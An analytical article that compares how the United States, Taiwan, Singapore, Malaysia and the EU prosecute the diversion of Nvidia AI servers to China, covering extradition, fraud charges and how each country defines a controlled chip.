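A server can leave the United States lawfully, reach a buyer in Kuala Lumpur, and then go on to Shenzhen in a sale between two people who have never been to the United States. If they know that American rules forbid the sale, they commit a US crime, but they may not be breaking any law where they live. Since 19 November 2026, most sellers have needed a licence to send such a server to Malaysia, but similar resales can still happen with servers already there or in countries the new rule doesn't cover.

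### A claim that follows the goods

ECRA covers reexports of items under US jurisdiction "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons". American judges normally presume that a statute applies only within the United States, but this wording is clear enough to overcome that presumption. Jurisdiction is based on the goods' American origin or technology.

Governments generally accept that a state may regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens do abroad. They have been less willing to accept rules that apply to a product wherever it goes. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to ban foreign subsidiaries of American firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. A Dutch subsidiary, Sensor Nederland, withheld an order of geophones (sensors that pick up vibrations in the ground) because of the ban. A court in The Hague ordered it to deliver them, holding that international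 law gave the United States no basis for binding a Dutch company with the ban. Reagan lifted the ban that November. The dispute concerned the seller's American ownership, so it doesn't settle whether the United States may control the resale of American goods.

Asian governments now mostly tell companies to respect the US rules, but they leave enforcement to the US. Taiwan's trade office reminded firms in May that the US applies its chip controls to non-American companies and that they should comply (曾, 2026, *台人涉違法銷售輝達晶片伺服器 經部籲業者勿違規*). Singapore's government told its parliament in February 2025 that it had no legal duty to enforce another country's unilateral controls, although it expected companies to take them into account.

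### Why extradition needs two crimes

American agents can't arrest a broker in Johor, but the US government can put his company on the Entity List, wait for him to travel somewhere he can be arrested, or ask Malaysia to extradite him. Extradition treaties usually require "dual criminality": the conduct must be a serious crime in both countries, though the offences can have different names. Under most modern treaties, each offence must be punishable by more than a year in prison. Older ones, such as the 1931 treaty that still applies to Singapore, list the offences they cover.

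Lim Yong Nam, a Singaporean, was accused of helping to send 6,000 American radio modules to Iran, some of which were later found in roadside bombs in Iraq. In 2012 Singapore's High Court refused to extradite him to the United States because the treaty did not cover the US charge, conspiracy to defraud the United States. Two years later he travelled to Indonesia, where police arrested him. Indonesia extradited him in 2016, and an American judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison.

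Extradition is easier when the charge is based on deception. When the United States sought Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, from Canada over dealings with Iran, her lawyers pointed out that Canada had no matching sanctions. A Canadian judge ruled in 2020 that she was essentially accused of deceiving a bank, which is also fraud in Canada. Meng returned to China in 2021 after a deal with American prosecutors, so the charge never went to trial. By the same reasoning, a broker who falsely tells a server maker that the machines will stay in Malaysia has probably committed an extraditable offence, even where the resale is legal.

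The United States has no extradition treaty with Taiwan, and Taiwanese law bars extraditing its citizens. A Taiwanese suspect who stays in Taiwan can therefore be tried only there, under Taiwanese law.

### Four answers compared

| | What defines the controlled chip | Maximum penalty | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Its own control list, with no special limit for AI chips yet | Five years in prison for a restricted destination, which China is not for chips; otherwise a fine of NT$3 million | Nine people charged, mainly with breach of trust and forgery |
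| Singapore | Nothing, because the offence is a false statement | 20 years for each fraud charge | Five people and six companies charged |
| Malaysia | A catch-all clause applied to "high-performance" chips of US origin, with no number | Usually given as 10 years for an export with no weapons purpose | No prosecution widely reported |
| European Union | The common dual-use list, and often customs codes for Russia | Set by each member state; the maximum must be at least five years for sanctions breaches involving listed dual-use goods | No prominent case about AI chips |

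### Taiwan: the goods were on the list, but China wasn't

Taiwan's *Foreign Trade Act* (2019) requires a permit to export "strategic high-tech goods". The Ministry of Economic Affairs decides which goods and which restricted regions the rules cover. Sending listed goods to a restricted region without a permit carries up to five years in prison. Sending them anywhere else without a permit brings an administrative fine of NT$60,000 to NT$3 million, a suspension from trading for up to a year, or the loss of the exporter's registration. The top fine is a little under US$100,000, about a third of the price of one eight-accelerator server.

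Advanced chips were already strategic goods when the scandal broke, but the restricted regions for them were only Iran, Iraq, North Korea, Sudan and Syria, according to Lai Chung-chiang of the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, a think tank, quoted in Taipei Times (2026). Lai said China was missing because an order made under former president Ma Ying-jeou had removed it. China is on the list today only for 12 categories of wafer-making equipment, according to *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (許, 2026). Exporting finished chips from Taiwan to China would therefore not carry the risk of prison that exporting this equipment does.

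Taiwanese prosecutors had to use charges other than trading without a licence. On 24 August 2026, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office indicted eight people for breach of trust and forging documents over sales of Super Micro servers with Nvidia chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). A ninth person faces charges in a related case about money taken from a distributor. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine include one Nvidia employee and two from Super Micro.

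The case concerns 130 servers with Nvidia's B300, a later chip in the same family as the B200. According to prosecutors, as reported by the news agency UNB, 50 servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly to China, and eight went to Japan and then Hong Kong. The other 56 never left Taiwan. Prosecutors want five-year sentences for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager who allegedly authorised the release of the chips. TaiwanPlus' *Nvidia Manager Among Nine Indicted Over China Chip Sales* reports that the longest sentence sought is six years and mentions embezzlement of more than US$1 million, which may explain the difference.

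Breach of trust requires the defendant to have betrayed an employer, so it could apply to a manager who helped customers get round company rules but not to the owner of a small trading firm who sold his own servers to Shenzhen. If the owner's paperwork was accurate, he wouldn't be guilty of forgery either. At $300,000 a server, the 74 machines that got through were worth at least $22 million, and a single maximum fine would be less than half of one per cent of that.

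Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in October that Taiwan would add AI servers and cutting-edge chips to its controlled items and make shipping them to China a crime, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. He gave no date. He said some of the controls would correspond to American ones because of commitments in this year's trade deal with Washington. TechNews' *台灣強化高科技貨品出口管制，經濟部積極回應並更新實體清單* (2026) had reported in June that officials were considering a threshold based on computing power.

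No new Act is strictly necessary. If the ministry announced that China was a restricted region for these chips, the existing five-year penalty would apply to the next shipment. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, made a similar point at a parliamentary hearing on 2 November, suggesting a separate ministerial list of goods for China. Some legislators want the ban in the statute. Their bill, described in 聯合新聞網's *我擬限制晶片、半導體關鍵材料及零組件出口至中國大陸？*, would raise the maximum sentence to ten years and the fine to between NT$5 million and NT$10 million, and would apply the same penalty to anyone who ships to China through a third country. The third-country clause matters more than the longer sentence, since 58 of the 74 servers took such a route. The ministry would still have to publish the list of "specific integrated circuits".

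### Singapore: a crime with no chip in it

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip. The law minister, K. Shanmugam, stressed that no foreign government had asked for it, according to The Exchange Asia's *Three Men Facing Nvidia Chip Fraud Charges Receive Additional Charges*. In February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, and prosecutors charged three men the next day. Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025) gives the maximum sentence as 20 years in prison, the same as under ECRA.

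Three executives of Aperia International, a Singapore company, are accused of telling Dell that Aperia would be the end user of the servers when it would not. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) describes a similar charge, in which the men allegedly promised Super Micro that only the authorised recipients would get the goods. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendants wrote, that it was false and that they were dishonest, but does not have to prove how fast the processors were.

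That has made the case easy to extend. By July, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, the charges covered purchases from Dell, Super Micro and Asus, and police had blocked the sale of a S$55 million bungalow. Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, reports that Aperia's chief executive, Alan Wei, allegedly put more than S$38 million of the proceeds into a house. Wei denies the charges.

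In November prosecutors charged a buyer further down the supply chain, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he faces 41 charges over 917 servers. According to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, his two companies bought the servers from Aperia for more than US$100 million, and police say the companies had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison. Reasonable grounds for belief are much easier to prove than wilfulness, so a reseller who never lied to anyone can face a longer sentence on this charge than Taiwan's export law allows.

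The 917 servers cost about $109,000 each on average, far less than a new machine with eight H200s, and Singapore's authorities don't claim that every one contained Nvidia chips. A law with a TPP threshold would have required prosecutors to check each server, even though the machines had gone to Malaysia. The fraud charges don't require those checks.

But the method works only if the supplier asked about the end user and was deceived. A broker who buys used H100s at auction may never sign an end-user statement, and in the Taiwanese case people inside Nvidia and Super Micro allegedly knew what was going on. The defence can also question whether Dell lost anything, since it was paid. Prosecutors will presumably answer that Dell would never have sold the servers had it known the truth.

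Singapore also has an export law, the Strategic Goods (Control) Act, with a list of controlled goods based on international agreements. A first offence carries up to two years in prison and a fine of up to three times the value of the goods. The maximum prison term for fraud is ten times as long, so prosecutors have little reason to argue about whether a server is on the list.

### Malaysia: a permit for "US-origin" chips

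On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that a permit was needed to export, transship or transit high-performance AI chips of US origin. The chips were not on the country's strategic items list, so the ministry relied on a catch-all clause, section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010. Under that section, exporters must give 30 days' notice before exporting an unlisted item that they know or suspect will be used for a "restricted activity". The ministry said it was still considering whether to list the chips.

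A prosecutor would have three problems with Malaysia's announcement. It sets no numerical threshold for "high-performance". The restricted activities in the Act concern weapons of mass destruction and their delivery, so a defendant who sold servers to a Chinese online shop could argue that the clause never applied to him, despite the announcement. And "US origin" wrongly describes most of Nvidia's chips, which are made abroad and fall under US law through the foreign direct product rule. Malaysia could fix all three problems by putting 3A090's figures on its own list and dropping the reference to origin.

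The permit also covers only goods that leave Malaysia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. Nothing in the export rules, including the July permit, obviously forbids such training or resales between Malaysian companies.

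### European Union: strict about Russia, vague about China

An EU directive of April 2024 (Directive 2024/1226) required member states to make breaches of sanctions a crime by May 2025, a deadline many missed. Serious negligence is enough for an offence when the trade is in military goods or in dual-use goods on the EU control list. An exporter who ignores glaring signs that such goods are going to Russia can therefore commit a crime in the EU without the wilfulness that ECRA requires. When listed dual-use goods are involved, whatever their value, the maximum prison sentence for an individual must be at least five years. For the gravest offences, national law must allow fines on companies of at least 5 per cent of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

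The directive applies only to EU sanctions, and the EU has no sanctions that generally ban AI chip sales to China. An unlicensed sale to China falls under the Dual-Use Regulation, which leaves penalties to each member state. In Germany the usual maximum is five years in prison.

The EU list determines whether a server needs a licence. Its long-standing test for computers is Adjusted Peak Performance, the 64-bit measure that replaced MTOPS in American law, with a limit of 70 trillion weighted operations a second. At the lower weighting of 0.3, eight H200s score about 161, which is over the limit. Eight H800s score about 2.4 because they have almost no 64-bit speed. An update in force since November 2025 added some advanced computing chips, but the Commission's summary of it contains no TPP figure, so an exporter has to check each new entry.

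For Russia the EU relies heavily on customs codes instead, so it treats an accelerator board and an office motherboard under the same code alike. Since March 2024, EU exporters of the most sensitive goods have had to include a contract clause forbidding the buyer to re-export the goods to Russia. The EU punishes exporters who leave the clause out, but it claims no power over a buyer in Dubai, for example.

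European courts have given long sentences for sanctions offences. In July 2024, before the directive took effect, a court in Stuttgart sentenced a businessman to six years and nine months for supplying Russia with about 120,000 electronic parts, some of a type used in military drones.

### One shipment, several investigations

In the Singapore case, evidence from other countries has been slow to arrive. The Standard's *Singapore case against three on AI chip fraud charges adjourned* reports that police needed more time in 2025 because they were waiting for replies from abroad. The latest defendant is due back in court on 4 January 2027, almost two years after the first arrests.

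Different definitions add to the delay because each country's police collect the facts needed to prove their own offence. A Singaporean detective investigating fraud needs the email to Dell and the bank records. An American prosecutor charging a completed export also needs to know which chips left, and when. If nobody in Singapore recorded serial numbers before the servers went to Malaysia, the American case may lack its best evidence, even though the fraud case is unaffected. Investigators can avoid this by agreeing at the start to record the model and serial number of every board they find, even if local law doesn't require it.

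The order of the trials also matters, because many extradition treaties forbid surrendering someone for an offence that the requested country has already tried. A Singaporean acquitted of lying to Dell would have a good argument against extradition on a US charge based on the same lie, but a weaker one against a charge about the later shipment to China.

A treaty with one worldwide threshold is unlikely. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use lists, works by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block a new entry. Taiwan is not a member, according to BIS's *Taiwan Export Control Information*, and neither are Singapore and Malaysia. But countries can copy entries from one another's control lists without a treaty. In 2009 Taiwan adopted the EU's list, and in February 2026 it added advanced 3D printing, quantum computing and a new type of transistor, according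 to 聯合新聞網's *出口管制擬升級？*. The United States and several allies had already adopted similar controls outside Wassenaar.

If a country copies 3A090 by writing the 4,800 TPP threshold into its own list, the two lists will no longer match once BIS changes the number. If it refers to the American entry "as amended" instead, it lets American officials decide what its citizens can be imprisoned for, and some courts wouldn't allow that. In 2016 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a criminal provision on beef labelling because it left a ministry to decide which breaches of EU rules were crimes. Governments could more easily agree on a shared table listing each chip model's TPP, which every country would publish under its own law and update on a fixed date.

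Taiwan will probably adopt something close to the American threshold, since it has promised Washington it would. Singapore and Malaysia could adopt it too, because listing a chip commits them to very little. The American rule also treats China as a forbidden destination, which would be much harder for them to accept. Taiwan's law had no such provision when the 74 servers left.
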